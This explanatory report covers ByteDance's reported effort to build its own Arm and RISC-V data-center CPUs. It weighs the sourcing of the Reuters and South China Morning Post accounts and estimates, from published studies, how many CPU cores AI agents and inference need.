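# ByteDance's project to develop its own data-center CPUs

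## What did Reuters report, and what is a data-center CPU?

The news agency Reuters reported on 28 May 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video app TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, is developing its own central processing units (CPUs) for its data centers. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. Servers that run AI models also need CPUs, and ByteDance has been buying them from the American companies Intel and AMD. Reuters reporters Liam Mo and Fanny Potkin cited three people familiar with the matter, who withheld their names because the plan is not public. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment and has not confirmed the project since.

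ByteDance says Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo led the team that founded the company in 2012. It released the app Toutiao that year, the Chinese short-video app Douyin in 2016, and TikTok, for users outside China, in 2017. In January 2026, ByteDance gave control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture led by US investors and kept a stake of nearly 20%, Axios reported in *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

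Doubao is the name of both the chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. The chatbot had passed 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao's general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Coze is a platform where customers build AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. Volcano Engine, the cloud division, rents out computing power and access to the Doubao models. Its president, Tan Dai, said the models handled 180 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in June 2026, according to ifeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is about two billion tokens a second, and Tan said the traffic had grown more than tenfold in a year. Companies with data centers on this scale are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also hyperscalers, and all three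 are developing their own CPUs.

### Who said what

All three people said that ByteDance is developing CPUs. Mo and Potkin also report that ByteDance is pursuing two designs in parallel and has approached several outside companies for help. They attribute both points to "the sources" without giving a number, which most likely means all three.

The two designs use different instruction sets, the basic commands that a processor understands. Programmers have to prepare software for a particular instruction set, so this choice determines which existing programs a new CPU can run without further work. Intel's and AMD's server CPUs use x86. One ByteDance design uses Arm, which the company of that name licenses to chip designers, and the other uses RISC-V, an open standard free for anyone to adopt. According to the sources, ByteDance is still weighing which would suit its data centers better in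 the long run. Mo and Potkin add that large technology companies often develop two designs at once as a hedge, because they can test both before committing to an expensive production run. The reporters offer this explanation themselves and do not attribute it to anyone who knows ByteDance's reasons.

ByteDance wants the outside companies to work on the design and help it secure capacity at a foundry. Foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in China, manufacture chips that other companies have designed. Their capabilities depend on their process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology labeled by a size in nanometers. A smaller number means a newer generation, and usually a chip that does more work for the same electricity. Customers compete for production on the newest nodes, so a newcomer without a record of large orders has reason to look for a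 partner that has one. Mo and Potkin do not name any partner, foundry or node.

Two of the three people said ByteDance sped up its project in response to Intel and AMD raising their prices by 10% to 35% from one quarter to the next.

The remaining details come from one person, whom the article calls the first source. This person said that ByteDance plans to use the CPU in its own servers and data centers to support internal operations, and that the CPU project is at an early stage. The person also said that ByteDance is preparing a massive rollout of agent products, including Coze. By this account, ByteDance does not plan to sell the chip to other server owners. The article leaves open whether Volcano Engine's customers might one day rent time on it.

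The statement about the agent rollout is the easiest to check against public events, and they support it fairly well. In February 2026, three months before the CPU story, ByteDance presented its Doubao 2.0 model as one for the "agent era", according to The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for 'agent era'*. On 25 August it launched Doubao Work, an agent for office tasks, which Yicai Global covered in *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. The product had more than 8 million daily users by 18 November, according to the company's announcement in 吕 (2026), *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* reported that a personal agent codenamed Spell would follow within weeks.

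Coze, the only product the source named, has fared worse. *IA do TikTok ganha reforços para enfrentar a Tencent na China* (2026), an Exame article citing Bloomberg, reports that ByteDance began folding the Coze team into Doubao in August. TMTPost's *字节的AI战略收拢* reports that on 29 October Coze announced the end of its enterprise plans, which will accept no new customers from 30 November 2026 and close by the end of 2027 at the latest. The source seems to have been right about ByteDance's direction, although its example is now out of date.

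"Early stage" is much vaguer. Chip designers usually measure progress by the tape-out, when they send the finished design to the foundry for its first fabrication. Before that, the chip exists only as files and simulations. Mo and Potkin do not report how far ByteDance was from a tape-out, or give a schedule, budget or number of cores. A month later, Chen (2026) reported in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that ByteDance aimed to settle the design by early 2027.

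### How a CPU and an accelerator share the work

A server CPU consists largely of cores, processing units that can each run a program independently. A core can switch quickly between different tasks and follow a program with many conditions, such as opening an account if the password matches or fetching a video from another building if there is no local copy. An internet company's computers spend much of their time on this kind of work, and many of its servers contain no other large processor.

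An accelerator is a chip for the bulk arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This design suits AI models well. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers set during training. In the simplest kind of model, each new token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 16 billion operations per token. A CPU can do this arithmetic too, but far more slowly.

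AI companies therefore put both chips in the same machine. In *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) used servers that each had 64 CPU cores and eight Nvidia GPUs. They studied inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text reaches the server as a web request. A program on the CPU splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary, since the model can compute only with numbers. A scheduler, also on the CPU, groups the question with those of other users and reserves GPU memory for intermediate results. The CPU then launches the model's calculations on the GPUs, which process the whole question and score every token that could come next.

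Control then returns to the CPU, where software processes the new token, checks whether the answer is complete, adds other users' requests to the group or removes them, and launches the next round of calculations. This repeats for every token, or every few tokens, until the answer ends.

In *Blink*, Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) write that all mainstream serving software uses this back-and-forth. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 GPU, using recorded conversations that averaged 1,019 tokens of input and 463 tokens of answer. The first token arrived after 74 milliseconds on average, and each later one took about 13 milliseconds. At that speed, an answer of average length takes around six seconds and involves several hundred returns to the CPU.

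The researchers then left the GPU alone and had the CPU compress a large file while the server handled requests. Under the heavier of two test loads, the server's output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961. The time within which 99 out of 100 requests received their first token rose from 0.15 seconds to 21 seconds. Nearly all the added delay came before the first token. After that, tokens arrived almost as quickly as before, at just under 15 milliseconds each on average.

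Chung and colleagues studied the same problem by varying the number of CPU cores available to the serving software, from one more than the number of GPUs up to eight per GPU. With long inputs, the smallest allocation made the wait for the first token 1.47 to 7.11 times as long as with more cores, and some requests had still received no answer after 200 seconds. The GPUs had spare capacity, but the CPU could not keep them busy. Since a CPU core costs a small fraction of what a GPU does, Chung and colleagues recommend buying more cores. A company with plenty of accelerators can therefore lose much of their value if it has too few CPUs, which helps explain why a hyperscaler would design its own CPU.

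This argument has a limit, because the constant return to the CPU comes from how today's software is designed, and software can be designed without it. In *Blink*, a system built by Siavashi and colleagues, a processor on the server's network card handles requests and the GPU does the scheduling. It generated up to 2.1 times as many tokens a second as conventional software, even when nothing else was running on the CPU. If such designs spread, answering a plain question will take less CPU time than it does now. The server would still keep its CPU, which *Blink* removes only from the token-by-token loop, partly so that data-center operators can use it for other work.

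The chip in the Reuters report is a CPU in this sense, and would work beside accelerators rather than replace them. If ByteDance succeeds, it will need fewer processors from Intel and AMD, but just as many Nvidia GPUs or other accelerators as before. Some of the coverage got this wrong. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs*, for instance, said Reuters had reported that the ByteDance design was inspired by Groq's "language processing units", which are chips for inference. Mo and Potkin mention Groq only in a closing passage about Nvidia, which had used the startup's technology in its own system.

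ByteDance also has an accelerator project, which makes the confusion easier to understand. *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists four separate lines of chip development at the company: AI chips, server CPUs, video processors and processors for moving data. The inference accelerator is codenamed SeedChip. According to 鲍, later versions of the CPU may run together with it.

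## How far has the project got, and how reliable are the reports?

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the most detailed account of the project's progress on 29 June 2026. It reported that ByteDance has used an early version of its own CPU since late 2025 and aims to mass-produce a new one in the second half of 2027. Three unnamed people gave the schedule, but only one of them mentioned the early version. A month earlier, one of Reuters' sources had said the project was at an early stage. ByteDance has confirmed neither account, but it did talk about server chips some years ago, and the Chinese press has since described the team that works on them.

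### The team behind the chip

On 16 March 2021, ByteDance told the business news service Yicai Global that it was developing Arm-based server chips and AI chips for its cloud, but did not disclose what it would use the chips for. The company was advertising in Beijing and Shanghai for people to design chips, verify the designs and write the accompanying software tools, according to *ByteDance Is Hiring in Beijing, Shanghai to Make AI Chips* (Zhang, 2021). An Arm-based server chip is most likely a CPU, although some chips that handle a server's network traffic also have Arm cores. This statement is the closest ByteDance has come to confirming the project, but it is more than five years old, and nobody has reported whether today's CPU grew out of that work.

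ByteDance was more guarded in 2022, when it had 31 chip jobs on its website. Pan's *TikTok owner ByteDance opens 31 chip design jobs, joining Big Tech* reports that the company confirmed it was hiring, but said the team was still at a preliminary stage and was exploring application-specific chips for ByteDance's own use. "Application-specific" usually means designed for one kind of job, such as processing video, so the statement may not have covered CPUs. But that July, the Chinese outlet China Star Market reported a server chip group, alongside groups for AI chips and imaging chips. According to TechNode's *ByteDance is hiring engineers to develop chips* (2022), the server chip group's new head had been a senior employee at the American chip company Qualcomm, and ByteDance had hired others from Arm and from Huawei's chip designer HiSilicon.

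In early February 2026, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, citing the Chinese technology outlets IT Home and 36Kr, reported that ByteDance had more than 1,000 people working on chips, including over 500 on AI chips and about 200 on CPUs. Smaller teams worked on video processors and on data processing units, which manage a data center's network traffic. ByteDance had just reorganized the chip business, and its former head, Wang Jian, no longer ran it. Yu Hongbin, who led the CPU team, and Shi Yunfeng, who led the AI chip and data processing unit teams, would now report directly to a company vice president, Yang Zhenyuan, according to the site's article *不再受制於美方斷供 字節跳動自研晶片團隊已超千人*.

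These details are specific, with names that people in the industry could check, and they describe a team with its own head and a short reporting line to senior management. The numbers appear often but are less well supported than that suggests. 鲍 gave the same ones at the end of June without citing a source for them, so they were probably copied from one article to another. Accounts of the start date also differ slightly. 聯合新聞網 says ByteDance's chip work began in 2020, while the Chinese business outlet LatePost dates the AI chip team to 2019.

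On 14 February, a person familiar with the chip team told another Chinese outlet, Blue Whale News, that the team was about to hire on a large scale in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere. The person said the team had achieved several successful first-pass tape-outs, meaning that the chips worked the first time a foundry made them. 鍾 reports in *字節跳動晶片團隊將啟動規模化招聘 多款雲端晶片已量產部署* that some early projects had gone into mass deployment. The person was describing the whole chip team and did not mention CPUs, so the deployed chips could all be video processors. If one of them was a CPU, this would be earlier support for what Chen's source said in June.

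### The schedule and the early version

According to all three of Chen's sources, ByteDance wants to settle the new CPU's design by early 2027, then begin mass production and wider deployment in the second half of that year. One source said ByteDance might bring the tape-out forward because it needs the chips urgently. Chen also reports that the company is working with Qualcomm.

These dates are targets, and Chen reported them almost five months before the US rules of 19 November 2026, which have put the chip's manufacture in doubt. No later report appears to confirm or revise the dates.

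The reported dates also leave little time between the final design and volume production. 鲍 cites unnamed industry analysts who say this step usually takes 18 to 24 months. A design that became final in January 2027 would then reach volume production between July 2028 and January 2029. To meet the target of the end of 2027, ByteDance would have had to finish the design by about the middle of 2026. 鲍 gives both the interval and the target in the same article but doesn't mention the conflict. The analysts' figure may be too long for this chip, or the target may be optimistic.

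An earlier tape-out would help. 鲍 describes it as sending a trial version to the foundry before the design is final, so that testing can begin while the engineers finish their work. This could save months, but 鲍 may have read too much into the original report, in which Chen wrote only that the tape-out could happen sooner.

The early version is harder to assess, because "used in-house" can mean a few test servers or thousands running Douyin. 鲍, citing TMTPost and other Chinese outlets, adds that the chip carries part of the load in ByteDance's data centers, but this is still vague, and the outlets may have been elaborating on Chen's report. Chen's reference to "wider deployment" in 2027 suggests that present use is narrow. So does a Reuters report from May, which still described Intel and AMD as the company's suppliers.

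If the early version is a working chip, though, ByteDance must have already completed one tape-out, sending a design to a foundry before the end of 2025 and receiving chips good enough to run. Nobody has reported which foundry made them.

### Do "early stage" and "already in use" conflict?

The two statements are consistent if they refer to different generations of the chip. ByteDance would then have one CPU in limited use and a second in development, and the person who spoke to Reuters would have been talking about the second. Chen's report directly supports this reading, since it calls the chip planned for 2027 "next-generation" and distinguishes it from the version already in use. The timing is also plausible, because ByteDance was developing Arm-based server chips in 2021 and could well have had one running by the end of 2025.

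Mo and Potkin offer less support for the claim that an early version exists. They spoke to three people who knew about the plan, but they describe a single project and do not mention an existing chip. Any of the three sources would have had good reason to bring it up, though perhaps they did not know about it or did not think a small trial worth mentioning. Chen's other two sources did not vouch for the early version either, as far as the attribution shows.

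"Early version" could also mean a prototype of the chip that ByteDance plans to mass-produce. In that case, both sources were describing the same CPU, and one of them considered it early because it was far from mass production. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Eyes Next-Gen In-House CPU for 2H27 Mass Production* (2026) refers to an "earlier version", which sounds more like a previous generation, but this is only a paraphrase of Chen.

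None of these readings fits the schedule entirely. Early 2027 is about seven to ten months after the Reuters report, and a server CPU that close to its final design would normally be well past an early stage. ByteDance was also still choosing between Arm and RISC-V at the time of the report. It could leave that choice until late in the project if it was developing two designs, as Reuters' sources said, but both would have to be well advanced by then. The person who said "early stage" may have meant only that the chip was far from large-scale use in data centers.

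The most likely explanation is still that there are two generations of the chip. That requires only that Reuters' sources left something out, whereas the alternatives require that Chen's source was wrong or that Chen used "next-generation" loosely. But the claim that a chip has been in use since 2025 comes from one anonymous person, so it is less certain than ByteDance's intention to build one. Reuters and the South China Morning Post each had three sources for the project itself, though some may be the same people.

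### The resignation in November

On 13 November 2026, TechNode relayed a LatePost report that Shi Yunfeng, ByteDance's AI chip chief, who joined the company in 2018, had submitted his resignation and was handing over his work. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), his team's accelerator, modeled on Google's Tensor Processing Units, reached tape-out in 2026 but did not perform as well as ByteDance had hoped. The team is now working on a successor, TechNode reported.

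The disappointing chip was an accelerator and Shi did not run the CPU team, so this is not necessarily bad news about the CPU. According to the February reports, Yu Hongbin ran that team, and there seems to be no report that Yu has left. Shi's departure could still affect the CPU if ByteDance moves engineers between teams or changes the management again, though LatePost's account, as TechNode reports it, mentions neither.

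The episode weakens one argument for expecting the CPU on time. In June, 鲍 argued that ByteDance's experience with first-pass tape-outs would help keep the CPU on schedule. A successful first-pass tape-out means that the foundry's first chips work as designed. They can still be too slow to be worth installing by the thousand, as apparently happened with the accelerator.

### Claims that grew in the retelling

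Most of the later coverage repeats Reuters or the South China Morning Post, and some of it adds claims that neither had reported. For example, 鲍 writes, without support, that tests of the early CPU went "better than expected". 鲍 puts the phrase in quotation marks but does not attribute it to anyone, even an anonymous source, and does not identify the tests or give any figures. TrendForce, one of the two sources 鲍 credits for the story, does not mention test results in its summary.

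鲍 also says the project team wants to push Intel and AMD gradually out of the core of ByteDance's computing and tailor the CPU to Doubao, Coze, short video and recommendations. This is plausible for a chip that ByteDance means to use itself. But 鲍 does not attribute this passage to anyone either, and it goes well beyond what Reuters' sources said about supporting internal operations.

Tom's Hardware attributed to Reuters the idea that Groq inspired the CPU, but it probably came from a different story. Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa had reported in The Information that ByteDance was developing an AI chip with a structure similar to Groq's. Their three sources also said that ByteDance was working with InnoStar Semiconductor, a Chinese startup, to build InnoStar's memory technology into that chip. Liu and Osawa do not call the chip a CPU. Tom's Hardware cites their report in its next paragraph and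 treats the InnoStar memory as part of the CPU project, so it seems to have mistaken two chips for one.

Tom's Hardware also wrote that ByteDance did not appear to have its own chip design teams and would rely on outside partners, but the February reports had already said the CPU team had about 200 people. The same Tom's Hardware article mentions that ByteDance began designing an AI accelerator in 2024. The mistake may come from Reuters' passage on outside partners. Deccan Herald's *ByteDance Custom Chips*, which carries the Reuters text, says only that the partners "assist", so ByteDance's own engineers could still be designing the chip. Tom's Hardware said the partners would manufacture the chip, which Reuters did not report.

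After the June report, a different error appeared in TechRadar's *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (2026), published on 7 July. Above the main text, it said that ByteDance wanted to build an AI accelerator within months to rival Nvidia's. The text itself correctly describes a CPU that is more than a year from mass production. TechRadar also wrote that ByteDance had never commented publicly on its chip development. Chen had said only that the company had never disclosed its progress, which is consistent with ByteDance's statements in 2021 and 2022.

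IlSoftware.it's *L'azienda cinese che ha creato TikTok ora vuole costruire un proprio acceleratore*, whose title is close to an Italian translation of TechRadar's opening line, then added details about the accelerator. It describes a chip for training and running language models that leaves out the parts a general-purpose processor needs, which is nearly the opposite of the CPU that Chen reported. It also says that the American chip company Broadcom might help with the design and TSMC with the manufacturing. This report is not enough to link either company to the CPU.

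### What nobody has reported

English and Chinese news coverage from July to early December 2026 appears to contain no new facts about the CPU. The chip news in those months concerned other projects. In October, for instance, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was close to a deal with Taiwan's MediaTek for custom AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *QCOM, AVGO, NVDA Stocks In Focus*. In a speech on 5 December, Zhu Wenjia, one of the managers of ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, said Chinese-made AI chips would become an important support for large-scale training. 聯合新聞網 treated the speech as a rare public account of the company's model work, and its article does not mention a ByteDance CPU.

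There seems to be no report that the new chip has taped out, or of when the early version did. The foundry, process node and number of cores are unknown for both. Without the core count, outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance is building a rival to Intel's and AMD's largest server processors or something smaller for a few selected jobs. No benchmarks, power figures, budget or production volume for the CPU have appeared. The early version's instruction set is also unreported, although the 2021 statement suggests Arm.

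Reports may confirm the tape-out before they fill the other gaps. If ByteDance is keeping to the schedule Chen reported, it should send the new design to a foundry within the next few months. A report of this would be the first evidence that the project had survived the November rules.

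## Why do AI agents need more CPUs?

An AI agent runs ordinary programs as well as an AI model, and those programs run on CPUs. A chatbot's work ends when the model has written an answer, but an agent that repairs software also has to open files, compile code and run tests. It usually does this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a mistake can't damage anything else. Several research groups have found that this work takes a substantial share of an agent's time. It is less clear how many more CPUs the work requires, because most sandboxes sit idle most of the time and could share cores.

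### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web application. The model can only write text, including commands for other software to carry out, such as running the application. The task therefore moves back and forth between the accelerator, which runs the model, and the CPU, which runs the other software.

| Step | What happens | CPU | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
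| 1 | Software turns the request and the list of available tools into tokens | Works | Waits |
| 2 | The model plans and writes its first command | Mostly waits | Works |
| 3 | A sandbox starts and loads the application's files | Works | Waits |
| 4 | Programs in the sandbox search the code and read files or a database | Work on the CPU | Waits |
| 5 | The model reads the result and writes a correction | Mostly waits | Works |
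| 6 | Programs in the sandbox compile the application and test it | Work, sometimes on several cores | Waits |
| 7 | The model reads the test results, then finishes or goes back to step 5 | Mostly waits | Works |

The CPU mostly waits, but it still has to handle each new token, as it does for a chatbot. Step 3 can be slow. According to *SpecBox* (2026), a sandbox takes several seconds to start, and a heavy one takes nearly 20.

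While an accelerator in a busy data center waits for one agent, it can serve other users. But the server often keeps the waiting agent's intermediate results in the accelerator's memory so that the model doesn't have to process the whole history again. Agents' histories are long, so these results take up a lot of space. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used traffic records from a commercial platform to calculate that 25 GB of accelerator memory has room for more than 176 ordinary requests but only 40 agent requests. A slow test on the CPU can therefore tie up memory on a much more expensive chip.

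*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed real tasks of this kind. It gave problems from public software projects to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recorded 144 runs on a 24-core desktop computer, using two models. The median run took about eight minutes. Depending on the model, 40–45% of the time went to the model's own work, 13–24% to tools and 31–48% to starting the sandbox and the agent. The start-up share was probably unusually high. Most of it came from preparing the sandbox's files, which averaged 3.5 GB, and a company that keeps sandboxes ready could avoid much of this delay.

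Testing was the largest part of the tool work. The agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the runs with one model and 97% with the other, and one agent ran it 56 times.

### How much of the work falls to the CPU?

How much CPU an agent uses depends heavily on its framework, the software that passes commands between a model and its tools. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) gave ten frameworks the same 11 coding tasks. The frameworks spent 47–78% of the time waiting for the model and roughly 22–43% running tools. MetaGPT started 117 programs for each tool call, while CAMEL started three. Some of the demand for CPUs may therefore come from wasteful software that companies can improve.

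Park and colleagues tested three other frameworks with a model on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Tools took 13–48% of the time, and the frameworks themselves took up to another 9%. These results roughly agree with those of Hong and of Zheng and colleagues, although the three groups used different models and computers.

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. They ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and a workstation GPU, the other with a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster H200 GPU. An agent that answered questions from a 115 GB document collection spent up to 89% of its time searching the collection on the CPU. Chung and colleagues quote a maximum of 90.6% from the same research. At the other extreme, an agent that sent its mathematics to an outside service spent 77–88% of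 its time running the model.

The maximum is a poor guide to agents in general. Raj and colleagues chose an exhaustive search method that uses CPUs heavily, and models of at most 32 billion parameters, which give the accelerator less work than the largest models would. Some of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs and so has an interest in the result.

In the comparison of the two machines, the coding agent's tools took 25% or 38% of the time on the first, depending on the set of problems, and up to 65% on the one with the faster GPU. If the model takes 60 seconds of a task and the tools take 40, doubling the accelerator's speed cuts the total from 100 seconds to 70 and raises the tools' share from 40% to 57%. A company that keeps buying faster accelerators will gain less and less from them unless the CPU work speeds up too.

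However, more cores won't necessarily speed up a single agent. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues recorded a model's answers to 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop CPU, so that every test ran the same commands. Going from one core to four made the median task only 3–5% faster, and going to eight brought little or no further gain. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz brought larger gains of 15% for one agent and 34% for eight running at once. Some tasks do benefit from extra cores, though. The paper cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a question-answering agent's delay fell thirteenfold when it had eight cores instead of two.

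At least for coding agents, the demand for CPUs seems to come mainly from the number of agents running at once. A hyperscaler could give each agent a core or two and run many in parallel, which suits a server CPU with many cores.

The cost of sandboxes matters more as models get cheaper. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared the cost of running three OpenAI models on a set of difficult command-line tasks. CPU and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. Among models that reached a fixed score on an earlier version of the test, the lowest price per million tokens fell from $4.50 for November 2025 releases to about $0.11 for July 2026 releases, while Amazon's price for renting CPU time hardly changed. These are the prices customers pay, not ByteDance's hardware costs, but they explain why a company with cheap models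 would start to worry about its CPU bill.

Accelerators still seem to use more electricity than CPUs. *KAIROS* (2026) describes accelerators as the dominant consumer of power when a data center serves agents. Raj and colleagues measured the energy their second machine used above its idle level. They attributed 10–16% of it to the CPU when up to eight coding tasks ran together and 33% with 128 tasks, while the CPU's share reached 61% in the document search. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that GPU readings alone missed 41–45% of a system's energy use, but that figure covers all the other components, not just the CPU.

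### How many CPUs would a million agents need?

The number of CPUs needed equals the number of agents, times the cores each one uses, times the share of agents active at any moment, divided by the cores per CPU. For example, suppose a million agents use two cores each, and 30% are running tools while the rest wait for the model. They need 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.3 = 600,000 cores, or 4,688 CPUs with 128 cores each. The table changes one assumption at a time.

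| Assumption | Cores needed | CPUs needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 600,000 | 4,688 |
| 1.5 cores per agent | 450,000 | 3,516 |
| 4 cores per agent | 1,200,000 | 9,375 |
| 20% of agents active | 400,000 | 3,125 |
| 43% of agents active | 860,000 | 6,719 |
| Every agent keeps its cores while waiting | 2,000,000 | 15,625 |
| 256 cores per CPU | 600,000 | 2,344 |

Two cores per agent is a reasonable allowance. *Beyond Energy* (2026) allots each agent 1.5 logical cores, based on observed use. Many CPUs present each physical core to software as two logical cores. Average use is far lower. Zheng and colleagues measured 7.6–13.2% of a single core over a whole run. At that rate, a million agents would keep only about 600 to 1,000 CPUs busy.

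The 30% figure is within Hong's range for time spent on tools. It may be too high for production, since Park and colleagues found that sandbox CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time.

The results in the table depend most on whether agents give up their cores while they wait. Li and colleagues write that a typical sandbox reserves a fixed amount of computing power for the whole task. Their system, TideSand, lets sandboxes share cores and delays a command until enough cores are free. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks in a given time as fixed reservations did. The starting case assumes a smaller gain from sharing, about 3.3 times, so it doesn't seem too optimistic.

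Sharing still requires spare cores, because many agents may start their tests at the same moment. If an operator wants its CPUs to be only 60% busy on average, the starting case rises to 7,813 CPUs. Shutting down every idle sandbox is not economical. Park and colleagues applied Amazon's prices to recorded agent runs and found that doing so after each command would cut the cost of the sandboxes themselves by 65%, but saving and restoring their contents would raise the total bill to 4.9 times that of leaving them open.

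Memory can also run out before cores do. *Beyond Energy* allots 12 GB to each agent, so a million agents would need 12 million GB. If each CPU came with 1,000 GB, the operator would need 12,000 CPUs to hold that memory, more than twice as many as in the starting case. Zheng and colleagues also found memory to be the tighter limit. They estimated that their machine's 128 GB would support 32 to 64 agents at peak use, and that those agents would use less than 36% of its CPU capacity. Moving an idle sandbox's memory to disk, as TideSand does, relieves the shortage without adding CPUs.

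### Will data centers need one CPU per accelerator?

*AI Inference Era*, published in June 2026 by the market research firm TrendForce, puts the ratio of CPUs to GPUs at 1:8 and rising toward 1:1 in inference clusters. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* gives a future range of 1:2 to 1:1.

TrendForce most likely means chips rather than cores, and clusters rather than single servers, so the extra CPUs could be in separate machines. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* predicts whole new racks of CPU servers beside the GPU racks.

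Arm estimates that a traditional AI data center needs about 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt of power and that one for agents needs 120 million, according to TrendForce. This fourfold rise would change the ratio of CPUs to GPUs from 1:8 to 1:2 if each CPU kept the same number of cores, but only to 1:4 if the number of cores per CPU doubled. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, has said that CPUs could outnumber GPUs when counted by core but may not when counted by chip, according to TrendForce's *ARM CEO Says Agentic AI May Drive CPU Core Counts to 512*. Arm and AMD both earn money from CPUs, so they have an incentive to predict high demand.

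The academic measurements allow a rough check of TrendForce's range. Park and colleagues ran 32 agent sessions on one H100, nearly filling the GPU's memory for intermediate results. If each agent reserves two cores, the sandboxes need 64 cores, or half of a 128-core CPU, per accelerator. Adding the existing one CPU per eight accelerators gives about one CPU per 1.6 accelerators, which is inside TrendForce's range. If the agents share cores and 30% of the agents are active at a time, the sandboxes need about 19 cores, and the ratio is roughly one CPU per 3.6 accelerators.

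TrendForce's forecast is therefore plausible if operators continue to reserve cores for each agent, but it looks too high if they learn to share cores well between agents. The calculation is based on one fairly small model. A larger model might need several accelerators to serve the same 32 agents, which would further lower the ratio of CPUs to accelerators.

At least one company already has far more CPUs than any of these figures imply. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a production cluster that runs agent applications on nearly 1,000 GPUs and a million CPU cores. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, a Chinese rival of ByteDance. At 128 cores per CPU, that would be about eight CPUs per GPU, though elsewhere the paper gives the number of cores as several million. Some of those cores may do other work, so agents alone may not require this many. Even so, the example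 shows that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs across a whole cluster can be very different from the ratio inside a GPU server.

### ByteDance's tokens and agents

ByteDance publishes the number of tokens that its Doubao models process, but it has not published how many agents it runs or how much CPU they use. The models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024, according to *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026). In February 2026, *TikTok creator ByteDance goes 'all-in on AI' with chatbot, video generator* (The New Indian Express) put the daily figure at more than 50 trillion. Volcano Engine announced on 2 April that it had passed 120 trillion, and by June it was 180 trillion, 1,500 times the May 2024 figure.

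These totals can't be converted into a number of CPUs, because equal numbers of tokens can involve very different amounts of CPU work. HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國* reports that one minute of generated video takes more than a million tokens, over 100 times as many as an ordinary text conversation. A business task for an agent takes several hundred thousand, and sometimes more than a million. A million tokens could therefore be a minute of video or a hundred conversations, which are mostly work for accelerators, or a single agent task, which may also keep CPU cores busy with searches and tests. HK01 considers video the real reason that Doubao's traffic doubled in the three months before April; if so, the increase is weak evidence of growth in agent use.

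Even for agents alone, tokens are a poor measure of CPU work. An agent usually resends its history to the model at every step. Twenty steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens add up to a million tokens, whether the agent compiled a large program at each step or only opened a small file.

Extreme cases show how widely the number of CPUs needed for sandboxes could vary. If all 180 trillion daily tokens went to agent tasks of a million tokens each, ByteDance would run 180 million tasks a day. If each task lasted eight minutes, the median for Zheng and colleagues, about a million agents would be running at any moment and would need some 4,700 CPUs, as in the starting case above. At 300,000 tokens per task, there would be about 3.4 million agents, needing nearly 16,000 CPUs. If all the tokens went to conversations and video, ByteDance would need no CPUs for sandboxes.

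The number of users is a slightly better guide. Doubao Work, the office agent, had more than 8 million daily users in November. If each gave it one eight-minute task a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, about 45,000 agents would run at once. Under the starting case's assumptions, they would need only around 210 CPUs. If each user gave it five tasks, spread evenly over an eight-hour working day, the agents would need about 3,200. Office tasks may be lighter than coding, and some may run on the user's own computer, so these numbers show only the possible scale. CPU demand from ByteDance's agents seems to depend more on how heavily people come to use them than on how many have signed up.

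ByteDance is encouraging heavier use. When Tan Dai announced the June token figure, he also showed more than 500 agents building a virtual city, with over a thousand rounds of tool calls, 李 reports. ArkClaw, another ByteDance agent, connects to office apps, messaging apps and online storage to find and process information across them, according to HK01. These products may matter more to future demand than Coze, whose enterprise plans are closing.

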